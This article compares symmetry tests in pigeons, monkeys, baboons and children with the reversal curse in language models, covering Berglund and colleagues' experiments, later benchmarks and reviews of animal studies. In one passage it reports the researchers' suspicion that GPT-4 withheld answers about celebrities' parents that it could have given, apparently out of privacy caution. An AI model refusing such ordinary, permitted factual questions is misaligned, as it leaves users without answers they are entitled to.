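# Symmetry learning in animals, humans and language models

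## What is symmetry, and how is it tested?

Symmetry, in the psychology of learning, means responding correctly from B to A after training only from A to B. A child who learns that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* can also answer "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, may fail to do so. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave several models extra training on invented facts like this one. The models often answered questions that kept the order of the training sentence, but almost never answered the reverse. A model's inability to produce A from B after training on statements that run from A to B is called reversal failure, or the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues tested no children, so the contrast with people rests on everyday experience and on separate experiments in psychology. Those experiments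 are much older than language models, and they provide a definition of symmetry and a standard procedure for testing it.

### Reflexivity, symmetry and transitivity

Sidman and Tailby (2006), in *Discriminação condicional vs emparelhamento com o modelo*, the Portuguese translation of an article they published in 1982, took their definition from elementary mathematics. They start from a learner who picks stimulus b whenever stimulus a is present, a stimulus being a picture, a colour, a spoken word or the like. They write this as aRb, "if a, then b". Watching the learner do it does not reveal whether a and b have come to belong together or whether the learner has only picked up a one-way rule. To settle that, Sidman and Tailby require three properties, all of which must appear without further training:

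- Reflexivity: aRa. The learner matches each stimulus to itself.
- Symmetry: if aRb, then bRa. The learner who picks b given a also picks a given b.
- Transitivity: if aRb and bRc, then aRc. The learner joins two relations that share a middle term.

A learner who passes all three shows stimulus equivalence, which means treating different stimuli as interchangeable. The stimuli then form an equivalence class.

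Sidman, Rauzin and colleagues (1982), in *A Search for Symmetry in the Conditional Discriminations*, illustrate the properties with a green patch, a vertical line and a triangle. Add a red patch, a horizontal line and a circle, and there are two classes of three. Suppose an experimenter trains colours to lines and lines to shapes:

| Relation | Class 1 | Class 2 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour to line (A to B) | green → vertical | red → horizontal | trained |
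| Line to shape (B to C) | vertical → triangle | horizontal → circle | trained |
| Reflexivity | green, vertical and triangle, each to itself | red, horizontal and circle, each to itself | tested |
| Symmetry | vertical → green; triangle → vertical | horizontal → red; circle → horizontal | tested |
| Transitivity | green → triangle | red → circle | tested |
| Symmetry and transitivity combined | triangle → green | circle → red | tested |

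Four trained relations leave fourteen to test. A learner could show transitivity without symmetry, getting from green to the triangle by chaining forward through the vertical line but failing to choose green when the vertical line appears first. Sidman and Tailby point out that rewarding a learner for matching red to red proves little about reflexivity, because the learner may be pairing "red" with "bright". The evidence for reflexivity is matching that carries over to new stimuli without reward.

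### Matching-to-sample

The usual test is matching-to-sample, where the subject sees one stimulus and then chooses another that goes with it. Sidman and Tailby ran it with eight children aged five to seven, using Greek letters because the children were unlikely to know them.

A child sat before nine round windows, one in the centre and eight in a ring. Each trial began with a sample, either a letter in the centre window or a recorded voice repeating a letter's name. When the child pressed the centre window, the sample stayed on and two or three comparison letters appeared in the outer windows, in positions that changed from trial to trial. If the child pressed the correct comparison, chimes sounded and a penny dropped into a tray, but neither happened after a wrong choice.

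The children moved on only after getting at least 19 out of 20 trials correct with two comparisons, 29 out of 30 with three, and 44 out of 45 once all nine trained pairs appeared together. These strict criteria matter because failing B to A is not evidence that a child lacks symmetry if the child never properly learned A to B. But meeting them does not show how the child (or pigeon) solved the task. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, describe three strategies that earn an animal the same food in even the simplest version, where the correct comparison is identical to the sample. With two stimuli, the animal can memorise which side to peck for each of the only four possible displays, learn a separate rule for each stimulus, or learn to pick whatever matches.

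Symmetry is tested on probe trials, which present an untrained relation, are mixed in with trained trials and usually carry no reward. *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)* explains that rewarding probes would teach the relation being tested, and that the rewarded forward trials between them keep the subject responding. But if every trained trial is rewarded and no probe is, a subject may notice the difference and stop trying. Sidman and Tailby therefore reduced the share of correct answers that earned a penny, in steps, from all of them to one in five before introducing any probes. More recent work also reduces feedback before the test. In *Feedback-driven event-related potentials in conditional discrimination*, human participants had to get all 16 trials right in each training block, then received feedback on only half the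 trials, then took the test with none.

Sidman and Tailby's direct symmetry test had 30 trials on trained pairs, from a letter in set D to a letter in set C, and 30 probes from C back to D. A child guessing among the three comparisons would get about 10 of the 30 probes right. Six of the eight children formed full equivalence classes. Four of them took this test, and none made more than about four errors. One of the two unsuccessful boys scored 37%, or 11 out of 30. In all his other tests, he got at least 90% of the trained D-to-C pairs right. By then the experimenters had stopped paying for any trial, in case he had noticed which ones were never paid, so that can't explain his score. He appears to have known the pairs only from D to C.

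The same procedure can be used with animals, with food in place of pennies. Sidman and colleagues rewarded their monkeys with banana pellets and showed them two comparisons per trial, which puts chance at 50%. Most of the children in that study reversed their pairs, but the monkeys and baboons did not.

### What a language model learns from a sentence

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it handles in small units called tokens (words or parts of words). Most current models learn by next-token prediction: training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, so that each token becomes more probable given the tokens before it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) writes the probability of a text with L tokens as a product:

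p(x₁ … x_L) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_L | x₁ … x_{L−1})

Training lowers a number called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of this product. The loss is high when the model gave the actual next tokens a low probability.

Training a model on the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" raises the probability of the title after the words "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of". The model must also predict the name, but the name opens the sentence, so there are no earlier words to predict it from. The sentence therefore gives no practice in producing the name from the title. Hawthorne is the source and *Abyssal Melodies* the target. These labels describe their roles in the forward direction and stay the same when the question is reversed.

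*Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which models trained on wholly reversed text learned about as well as ordinary ones, so there is little reason to think the loss favours left-to-right reading. But once the order is fixed, each sentence trains only one direction.

Models are first pretrained on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then trains them further on a small, selected set. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned their models on short documents, with 30 facts for each order and 30 wordings of each fact, and then asked questions in wordings that the training had not included.

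The knowledge a model picks up in this way is called in-weights knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters. In-context knowledge is information in the text the model is reading at that moment. Reversal failure is a failure of in-weights knowledge, since Berglund and colleagues note that GPT-4 has no trouble giving "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) reports that performance on transitive inference can also depend substantially on which kind of knowledge a model uses. A child facing a probe from C to D does not have the trained D-to-C trial on display, so the closest equivalent for a model is a question without the training sentence in the prompt.

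### Inverse relations

Reversing a fact is different from swapping its words. If a relation R holds from a to b, its inverse, written R⁻¹, holds from b to a:

a R b if and only if b R⁻¹ a

"Peter is the husband of Mary" reverses to "Mary is the wife of Peter". Exchanging the two names while keeping "husband of" gives a false sentence, so a model that doesn't produce it has not made an error. Some relations are their own inverses, such as "friend of", "spouse of" and the bare "goes with" that experimenters hope to find in matching-to-sample. Relational frame theory, an account of how people learn to relate things, uses the broader term "mutual entailment" for what a relation in one direction implies about the other direction. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) describes symmetry as the form that mutual entailment takes in stimulus equivalence.

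A reversal question about a named relation therefore makes two demands: the model has to know the inverse, and it has to get from the second name to the first. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, pulled these apart by training small models from scratch on invented families. After "A is the father of B", the question "Who is the son of A?" needs the inverse relation, but the names still come in the trained order, with A in the question and B in the answer. Asking whose son B is needs the inverse and the reverse order together. Under suitable training the models got over 95% of the same-order questions right, and their performance fell sharply when the order changed. So a model can have learned that "father" pairs with "son" and still not find A when given B. (The pairing is a simplification. In ordinary English the inverse of "father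 of" is "child of", and a test that uses real families has to allow for daughters.)

### What corresponds to what

The parts of the two tests correspond roughly as follows. This is an analogy between procedures that different researchers published separately, and it isn't based on a joint experiment.

| Matching-to-sample | Reversal test of a language model |
|---|---|
| Sample | Prompt containing the source |
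| Comparison chosen | Predicted answer (the target) |
| Reward for a correct choice | Loss, which falls as the correct text becomes more probable |
| Training criterion | Accuracy on forward questions after fine-tuning |
| Unrewarded probe from B to A | Reverse question, with no further training |
| Chance: one divided by the number of comparisons | Success rate of a random name from the training set |

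The comparison is loosest in the row on answers. A monkey choosing between two stimuli is right half the time by chance, and even a faint preference for the correct one would raise its score. A model has to write out a name without a list to choose from, and even guessing at random from the 30 names in Berglund and colleagues' set would be right only 3.3% of the time. This test could therefore easily miss a weak backward link. Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name, which is closer to a forced choice, and found no significant difference in any of twelve fine-tuning runs.

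Choice tests have the opposite weakness, because they can overstate what the learner has learned. *Examining Reject Relations in Stimulus Equivalence Simulations* (Carrillo, Yazidi and colleagues, 2025) adapted matching-to-sample for neural networks, including transformers, the family that includes GPT models. Some networks scored high on the equivalence tests, especially when training had shown them many wrong comparisons for each sample. A simple program that learned only associations did about as well. A learner can find the right comparison by ruling out the others, so a high score in this format is weaker evidence of equivalence than it looks.

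A child rewarded with pennies learns only whether each choice was right. Training a language model is closer to showing it the answer each time, because the loss compares its prediction with the actual text at every token, whatever the model would have answered. The loss also doesn't depend on appetite. Colombo and Scarf list hunger and the attractiveness of the reward among the things that can make one species look less able than another, and Sidman and colleagues reduced their monkeys' rations when error rates ran high. But a model's failure to answer can also be misleading. Berglund and colleagues suspected that GPT-4's training to protect private individuals led it to withhold answers about celebrities' parents that it could have given.

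The amount of experience also differs. Sidman and Tailby trained children on nine pairs, whereas language models are pretrained on a vast corpus. Many facts appear in that corpus in both orders, and outsiders usually cannot check which ones. Invented composers serve the same purpose for models as Greek letters did for the children, because the learner should not have met them before. The corpus corresponds better to the years a child has lived before entering the laboratory than to anything that happens during the experiment.

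The meaning of "direction" also varies. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, note that it can refer to order in time or to the roles that stimuli play. In Sidman and Tailby's apparatus, the sample and comparisons were lit together, so direction mostly meant role. In a sentence, it means the order in which A and B appear.

The two tests also differ in whether the reverse answer follows from the training. If "Uriah Hawthorne" and "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" refer to the same person, the reversed statement follows logically, so a model that cannot name the composer has missed a consequence of its own training sentence. But "if green, choose vertical" does not imply "if vertical, choose green", so a pigeon that guesses on a reverse probe has not broken any rule it was taught. Sidman and Tailby acknowledged that they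 labelled the symmetrical choice "correct" by convention, since no reward on the probes made it correct, and Navarro and Wasserman built sets of pairs in which the reversed choice counted as an error.

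## Which reversals do language models fail?

Language models trained by next-token prediction fail almost every reversal of a fact they have just learned from text that states it in only one direction. On facts they learned in pretraining, such as who founded a particular band, the strongest models tested in early 2026 do nearly as well backwards as forwards. Berglund and colleagues first showed the failure on newly learned facts in 2023, and their experiments are still the easiest to interpret because they invented the facts.

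### Facts learned during the experiment

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 write pairs of names and descriptions, asking that each description fit only one person, and divided the pairs at random into three sets of 30. In the first set the name always came first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"). In the second the description came first. The third set gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, to let the models pick up the pattern that such facts run both ways, and the researchers left these facts out of the test. The training text came to 3,600 short documents in all, and an answer counted only if it matched exactly. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows:

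| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because a whole description is harder to match word for word than a name. Comparing 96.7% with 0.0% is more useful, because in both cases the model read a description and had to supply a name. The only systematic difference was whether the name or the description came first in the training sentences, so difficulty producing names doesn't explain the model's failure on the reverse questions.

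The comparison with random names could have detected a weaker backward link, but it found none. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for the random one (closer to zero is more probable). The correct name was less probable than the random one in eleven of the twelve runs, but this may mean little, because every run used the same 30 facts and none showed a significant difference.

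The researchers then tried to fix the failure by varying the training settings, using GPT-3 models from 350 million parameters upwards, switching to Llama-7b (a model from Meta), and expanding the training text to 40,000 documents with 100 wordings of each fact. After training on the expanded text, a small GPT-3 model named the right person 99.9% of the time in the trained order and never in reverse. In another test, models read instructions such as "Answer with 'Charlotte's Web' when you see 'What was your favorite book as a child?'" and then had to answer the question. Llama models scored above 80% when the instructions put the question before the answer. When the answer came first, as in this example, they scored below 7%, which Berglund and colleagues attributed to guessing among answers that suited the question.

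The failure is probably not limited to fine-tuning on a few thousand sentences, which is not how a model learns most of what it knows. Berglund and colleagues point to two other projects from 2023 as evidence. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models from scratch on invented data and got the same complete failure. Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training texts contributed to the outputs of pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. Texts in which A came before B contributed far more to producing B from A than texts in the opposite order. Their method relies on a chain of approximations, but they applied it to models that had learned their facts through ordinary pretraining.

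Newer models have not changed the picture for newly learned facts. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* reports fine-tuning three next-token models on facts in one direction only, among them Qwen-3.5 4B, a recent model designed for reasoning. On T-REx, a set of facts that link an entity to a description through a named relation, the scores were:

| Model | Trained direction | Reverse direction |
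|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 87.3% | 2.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | 100.0% | 0.0% |

On pairs of parents and children, Qwen-3.5 scored 99% and 100% in the trained directions and 3% and 1% in reverse. The best reverse score across all three models and all the data was 15.9%, from Llama-3.1 on parents and children. The test cut off every answer at 32 tokens, about two dozen words, so Qwen-3.5, a reasoning model, had little room to reason. The test therefore shows that training for reasoning does not by itself create a backward link, but not how Qwen-3.5 would have done with more room to work out the answer.

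*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found much the same with Gemma-3 4B, a small model from Google. After ordinary next-token training, the model's accuracy on reversed facts stayed near 0%, even though the training text gave other facts in both directions.

These models are small by current standards, with four to eight billion parameters. The evidence that size doesn't help with new facts comes mostly from the GPT-3 family, where Berglund and colleagues found no improvement up to 175 billion parameters. It would be surprising if a much larger model trained in the same way behaved differently, but these experiments did not include one.

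Rewording the training text made no difference as long as A stayed in front of B, even with thirty or a hundred new wordings. In reviewing earlier attempts, Coda-Forno and colleagues note that adding sentences that put B first can work, but this risks distorting the statistics of the language, and someone or something has to produce the extra sentences. They tested a different kind of rewriting, in which each training example began with a copy of the fact that had one part hidden by a marker, followed by the complete fact. The model still predicted one token at a time, but when the marker hid A, it had to produce A with B already in its context.

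With this format, the instruction-tuned Gemma-3 4B correctly answered 45.0% of reverse questions about fictional celebrities and 16.7% of those about comparisons between nonsense words ("femp are more dangerous than glon"). Both scores fell to 0% when the marker never hid A.

So the rewriting works by giving the model practice at producing the source from the target. This is useful, but it is not symmetry. It is like giving a pigeon food on its reverse probes in the animal experiments. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2026) describes a redesigned model that comes closer to symmetry, because it reverses without specialised additions to its training data.

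### Facts a model already knows

Berglund and colleagues also tested whether the failure affected knowledge about real people, rather than invented composers. They took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for each one's mother and father. It could name a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of child and parent. They then asked GPT-4 to name a child of each parent. Since a parent may have several children, GPT-4 got ten tries, and one correct answer was enough. It succeeded for 33% of the pairs. For instance, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but not Tom Cruise as her son.

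Berglund and colleagues call any conclusion from this test tentative, mainly because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. Much text on the web starts with Tom Cruise and mentions his mother, and presumably much less starts with his mother. If the training data contained a pair only in the order child, then parent, a wrong answer is a reversal failure. If it also contained the other order once or twice, GPT-4 may simply have learned little from such a rare sentence. The 33% it got right are equally hard to interpret, since some of the training data may have stated those facts with the parent first.

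The way the pairs were selected adds to the difficulty, because the list contained only parents that GPT-4 had already named correctly. Its forward score was therefore 100% by construction, and any fact it recalled unreliably could lower only the reverse score. The researchers also warn that a slightly different prompt might have raised the scores. Their check with Llama-1 models suggests that training to protect private individuals doesn't fully explain the gap between the two directions, since those models had no such training and were also much better at naming parents than children.

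In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more careful test of familiar facts. They asked 13 models, up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, about 2,150 facts extracted from Wikipedia. They defined the direction of each fact by the order of its source text. For example, the article on the Scottish band Love and Money says that three former members of another band, Friends Again, formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The direct question asks for the bassist, who comes later in the text, and the reverse question asks which band Paterson formed with the three.

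Calderon and colleagues also distinguished between storing a fact and being able to recall it. They gave the model the opening of the article up to the answer, and counted the fact as encoded if the model could supply what came next. They compared the two directions on encoded facts only. This check serves the same purpose as the training criterion in matching-to-sample.

Twelve of the 13 models recalled fewer facts in reverse, but the gap was much smaller than for invented people. GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse ones. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma-3 failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version, but the larger version could not recall many of the additional facts on demand. Among the larger models, a growing share of the errors came from facts that the model could recall when asked directly but not in reverse.

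Reasoning made more difference than model size. Calderon and colleagues use "thinking" to mean writing out intermediate text before answering. With thinking, GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which shrank the gap between the directions from nine points to two. The gap narrowed at least somewhat in nine of the 13 models. The exceptions were Gemini-2.5-Flash and the Gemma models. The Gemma models had no special training for thinking and did it only because they were prompted to.

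Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that thinking helps a model find a fact it has stored. Their evidence is that thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the reasoning models had missed, but at most about 20% of the facts that were not encoded. This result would also fit a model that never goes backwards. If asked which band Paterson helped to form, a model could list Glasgow bands of the 1980s and check the bassist of each, using only the forward link from band to bassist. This method would also work only for encoded facts. A person who can't remember whose phone number ends in 42 can do the same by running through friends' names.

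GPT-5's 74% without thinking is not evidence of symmetry either, since the model may have learned many of the reverse answers from text that already stated the facts in that order. Many reverse questions also include extra clues. For example, many films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the benchmark asks which film *directed by Paola Cortellesi* premiered there, and a model might get the title from the director alone. These clues make the questions fair tests of knowledge, but they also make it harder to tell whether a model can get from B to A.

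Obscurity can also make facts harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of encoded facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name appears in print far less often than Tom Cruise's, so some of GPT-4's trouble with her in the celebrity test may have come from her obscurity rather than the direction of the question.

### Sentences that do not reverse

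One can object that failing to reverse a sentence is not a mistake. "Socrates is a man" does not make "a man is Socrates" a useful answer to anything, and a learner that reversed every sentence would soon believe a lot of nonsense. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) make the general version of this argument in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*. They object to the many tests of language models that assume sentences obey symbolic rules, as formulas do. Swapping the nouns in "the girl loves mosquitoes" changes both the plausibility and the kind of love. One benchmark used the rule that if X is more Y than Z, then Z is less Y than X. This works for "Anne is more cheerful than Bob" but not for "Anne is more cheerful than careful". On their view, a model that ignores such rules may be using language much as people do. Applied to reversal, the argument would be that word order carries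 meaning and a model is right to respect it.

The problem seems to be common. Calderon and colleagues built their benchmark from facts in ordinary prose, using an automatic system to write questions and web searches to catch ambiguous ones. They had to drop more than four in ten of the facts that had an acceptable direct question, because the system could not produce a reverse question that was valid, had a single answer and didn't give that answer away. Anyone who builds a reversal test by mechanically exchanging A and B will end up with many bad items.

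Tests can meet this objection by using better items and asking only for valid inverse relations. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, a test that only swaps the names may measure the opposite fault, over-reversal. The main experiments use valid inverses, since each invented description picks out one person, and "parent of" and "child of" are proper inverses. Models can evidently handle the inversion, because they reverse the same kinds of sentence almost perfectly when the sentence is in the prompt. The objection therefore can't explain the drop from 96.7% to nearly zero on well-made items.

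A narrower objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that a model might in some sense have worked out the reversed fact and still not produce it, because language models learn to predict what people write, which is not always what is true. Berglund and colleagues grant this, but they answer that people who write "A is B" often write "B is A" as well, sometimes in the same paragraph, so a good predictor of text should find "B is A" more likely after learning "A is B". In their measurements, training on "A is B" didn't raise the probability of "B is A" at all.

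### When the answer is among the options

All the tests so far required the model to write out its answer. Calderon and colleagues also gave each question in a multiple-choice version with three plausible wrong answers, and reverse questions were no longer harder. They were easier for nine of the 13 models, and there was little difference for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models hold the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a problem of recall. They compare it to a person being unable to recall an answer but recognising it at once.

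The result doesn't fully support that conclusion. In the multiple-choice version, the question about Bobby Paterson lists Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue as possible answers. The model can start from each band and check whether it leads to Paterson, which needs only the forward link. The question also says that Paterson formed the band with three members of Friends Again, which makes Friends Again an unlikely answer, and a model that guessed among the other three would be right a third of the time. A high score therefore shows that the model can verify the pairing when given both names, but not that it can recall Love and Money from Bobby Paterson's name.

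The likelihood test on invented people measures how probable each name is as a continuation of the description, without first showing the model the candidate names as a two-way choice would. The model therefore can't start from a candidate name and recall the description, which may be why the test found no sign that the model favored the right name, while multiple choice makes reversal look easy. But the two results also come from different kinds of fact, so settling whether this explains the difference would take a multiple-choice test on facts that a model had learned in only one direction.

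Matching-to-sample also allows forward recall. A child who sees C and must choose among three D letters could in principle look at each letter and recall what went with it in training. The standard animal and human procedure is therefore closer than the published tests of language models to the format in which models do well.

### Joining two separately learned facts

The counterpart of transitivity is combining a fact that leads from A to B with one that leads from B to C. Here too, models do better with familiar facts than with new ones. Writing out the middle step makes the task much easier, so the informative tests require an immediate answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on invented facts, could not combine two of them without writing out the middle step, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with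 a real one. Recent models have become much better at combining two real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (January 2026) tested models on questions such as which element has the atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. GPT-4 got 9.7% right, Claude Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%, while always giving the most likely answer would score less than 5%. The two newer models were helped by a meaningless count from 1 to 300 added after the question. Without it, Gemini scored 46%. Smaller models can struggle even when both facts are in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) told models with up to eight billion parameters that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, along with two similar pairs, and had them complete Bob's year of birth. The best model got about 50% right, compared with 33% for guessing, and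 most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added to the prompt.

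## How often do other animals show symmetry?

Most animals tested for symmetry have failed. In two reviews, 41% and about 30% of the animals showed at least some sign of it, and the 41% is too high. The animals that clearly succeeded had also practised something besides the A-to-B pairs. But most symmetry experiments looked only at the animals' choices when the pairs were first reversed. In *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)*, Thomas Chartier and Joël Fagot also measured how long baboons took to learn the reversed pairs, and found a reverse association that the baboons' first choices barely showed.

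### Three monkeys, two baboons and six children

Sidman and colleagues trained three adult rhesus monkeys to choose green when they saw a vertical line and red when they saw a horizontal one. In the test, the monkeys saw a colour and had to choose between the lines. Pigeons had failed similar tests in the 1970s, and the researchers wanted to rule out the less interesting explanations.

An animal that has seen lines only as samples may be confused when a line appears as an answer. So the monkeys also learned to match lines to lines and colours to colours, which gave them practice with every stimulus in both roles. As in Sidman and Tailby's experiment with children, the experimenters made rewards less frequent before introducing unrewarded probes and continued the trained trials during the test.

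The monkeys still didn't reverse. Two of them scored 55% and 52% on the probes, where chance was 50%, while getting more than 90% of the trained pairs right. The third monkey, which also received pellets for correct reversals, scored 56% and then 49% in its two tests. The extra pellets disrupted its performance on pairs it already knew, and its accuracy on one of them fell to 76% in the first test. Sidman and colleagues counted this as further evidence against symmetry, because rewarding reversals should not have disrupted the trained pairs if the monkey had understood them as symmetric.

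They then considered whether the test was unfair, because a monkey might learn the wrong answer along with the right one, as in "given vertical, choose green rather than red". An ordinary reversal changes the wrong answer from a colour to a line. In a second experiment, they kept the wrong answer the same in both directions. For one monkey, it was always a horizontal line. The monkey chose between green and the horizontal line when it saw a vertical line, and between the vertical and horizontal lines when it saw green, but it did no better.

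Another possibility was that matching colours to colours had not taught the monkeys to recognise a colour on its own. A monkey matching green to green can compare the two, but a reverse probe shows only one colour, so the monkey has to recognise green without seeing red beside it. The experimenters replaced these tasks with new ones in which the monkeys had to match green to an X and red to a plus sign, then the X to the vertical line and the plus to the horizontal one. One monkey failed to learn the pairs that started with X and plus in 130 sessions. It learned them only after practising with one line at a time, when it earned food for pressing the right line and for leaving the wrong one alone for three seconds. Even then it didn't reverse the original pairs, and when it saw red it almost always wrongly chose the vertical line.

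This version also happened to test transitivity. Green led to X and X led to the vertical line, so the monkey could have reached the right answer without reversing anything, but it didn't do that either.

Two baboons took the original version and scored between 44% and 49%. The experimenters then taught one of them the reversed pairs directly, giving it food for every correct reversal in 20 more sessions of 300 to 360 trials. Its choices on these pairs still fluctuated until about the thirteenth session.

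The six children, aged from four years and eight months to five years and nine months, worked for pennies with the same lines and colours. Four reversed the pairs on their first test with hardly any errors. One girl scored 17%, but she pressed both keys at once on a third of the probes, which the experimenters counted as errors, so her score exaggerates any preference for the wrong answer. The sixth child, a boy, scored 56%. Both passed after the experimenters changed the supporting tasks, much as they later did for the monkeys, but by then both had taken the test more than once, so the change may not be why they passed.

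The children's test had only 72 trials and the monkeys' had several hundred, but Sidman and colleagues checked the monkeys' first 72 trials separately and found no symmetry. A more serious problem is that the sample always appeared on the centre key and the answers on the outer keys. A monkey may have learned about "green on the outside", in which case green on the centre key would have been new to it in the test. The stimuli may also have suited monkeys poorly, and Sidman and colleagues suggested that the odours or calls of other monkeys might have given a different result. They did not determine whether the animals lacked the right experience or the ability.

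### Telling prior knowledge from quick learning

Rewarding an animal for correct reversals keeps it working, but makes its score harder to interpret. If it gets 70% right, it may have known the reverse pairs beforehand or learned them during the session. In 1977, Hogan and Zentall separated these possibilities by training pigeons on pairs such as vertical line to red, then dividing them into two groups. When shown red, birds in the consistent group earned food for choosing the vertical line, while birds in the inconsistent group earned food for choosing the horizontal line.

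If training from A to B teaches a pigeon nothing about B to A, both groups face a new problem with familiar pictures, so they should start near 50% and learn equally fast. If the birds have a reverse association, the consistent group should start above 50%. The inconsistent group should start below 50% and take longer to learn, because its birds will keep making a choice that earns nothing. Quick learning can't produce this pattern, since it raises the scores of both groups.

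Hogan and Zentall's two groups of pigeons differed over the first 28 test trials but not over 48, according to Chartier and Fagot, and the consistent group did not learn faster overall. Hogan and Zentall described the reverse association as "minimal". The difference could have disappeared because new learning soon overrode a weak association, or because the difference had arisen by chance. Each pigeon took only one version of the test, so the comparison also depended on the two groups being alike.

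D'Amato and colleagues improved on this in 1985 by giving each of six capuchin monkeys both versions and using stimuli that were easier to tell apart than the lines in the 1982 experiment. Two monkeys chose correctly about 80% of the time when food followed the reversed pairs, and 20–30% when it followed the opposite ones. Only one of them did this again on a second set of pairs, and the researchers suspected that it was responding to a resemblance between two of the stimuli.

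Later readers disagree about this result. Colombo and Scarf accept that two of the six monkeys showed significant backward associations, and object that other researchers usually cite the study as negative. Chartier and Fagot point out that each test had only 24 trials, six for each pairing. In their analysis, only one monkey, Dagwood, scored significantly above chance, and only in one session. This stricter reading seems safer, because an animal that guesses will get at least nine out of 12 trials right about 7% of the time. With six animals, the chance that at least one will do so is more than one in three.

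The capuchins did show transitivity, so they could combine trained pairs in the forward direction to reach an untrained answer. Their difficulty was with reversing a pair. The pigeons in the same study failed the transitivity test. Colombo and Scarf report that most species can pass tests of transitivity, but many of these are ranking tasks, where an animal learns to pick A over B, B over C and so on. "Ranks above" is not a symmetric relation, so ranking tasks don't test whether an animal can reverse a pair.

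### Why the pooled percentages mislead

Lionello‐DeNolf (2021), in *An update on the search for symmetry in nonhumans*, reviewed 16 studies with 94 pigeons, rats, capuchin monkeys and baboons, and about 30% of the animals showed symmetry. Her earlier review covered 24 studies, published up to 2007, with 229 animals:

| Animals | Tested | Counted as showing symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Pigeons | 182 | 76 (42%) |
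| Rats | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| Monkeys other than baboons | 15 | 5 (33%) |
| Chimpanzees | 6 | 2 (33%) |
| Baboons | 2 | 0 |
| Sea lions | 2 | 2 (100%) |
| All | 229 | 95 (41%) |

This table does not establish that rats are better at symmetry than monkeys, or that four in ten pigeons are capable of it.

Some experiments reported only group averages. For these, the earlier review counted every animal as a success if the group result was positive and as a failure if it was negative. A 1992 pigeon experiment by Zentall and colleagues contributed 32 successes this way, a third of all the successes. Without it, the success rate falls from 41% to 32%.

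The 1992 result could also be explained by a rule the pigeons learned about their own pecking. During training, choosing one picture led to food and choosing another led to a lit but empty food tray. In the test, the food or the empty tray came first, and the birds tended to choose the picture that had led to it. During training, however, the birds had pecked more at the sample that came before a food trial, so they may have learned "after pecking, choose this picture". Since pigeons peck at food and not at an empty tray, the same rule would have led them to the right pictures in the test without any reverse association.

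Urcuioli and DeMarse removed this problem in 1997 by having each sample lead to food on some trials and not on others, and their 15 pigeons still chose in line with symmetry. Pigeons therefore seem able to link food back to the picture that led to it. But food matters more to a pigeon than a coloured patch does. In García and Benjumea's experiment, the sample was the bird's own peck to the left or right, and 22 of 26 pigeons passed. These three experiments supplied 69 of the 76 successful pigeons, but none tested whether a pigeon that had learned to choose one picture after seeing another could do the reverse.

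The table lists ten successful rats, the same number as in an experiment by Bunsey and Eichenbaum, so the whole figure for rats probably comes from that study. Their rats dug for food in cups of scented sand, where the scent of one cup indicated which scent to choose next. After the rats had some practice reversing one set of pairs, the experimenters tested them on another. Rats with an intact hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, spent more time digging in the correct cup than rats with a damaged one. But the experimenters rewarded every test trial and had no inconsistent group, so the intact rats may simply have learned faster during the test.

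The results from two of the five successful monkeys are also doubtful. Their trainers had taught them to hold down the key for every stimulus in one class and to press it eight times for every stimulus in the other. A monkey could therefore pass by performing the same action on the answer as it had just performed on the sample. As Colombo and Scarf note, critics objected that the training had already covered the relations in the test.

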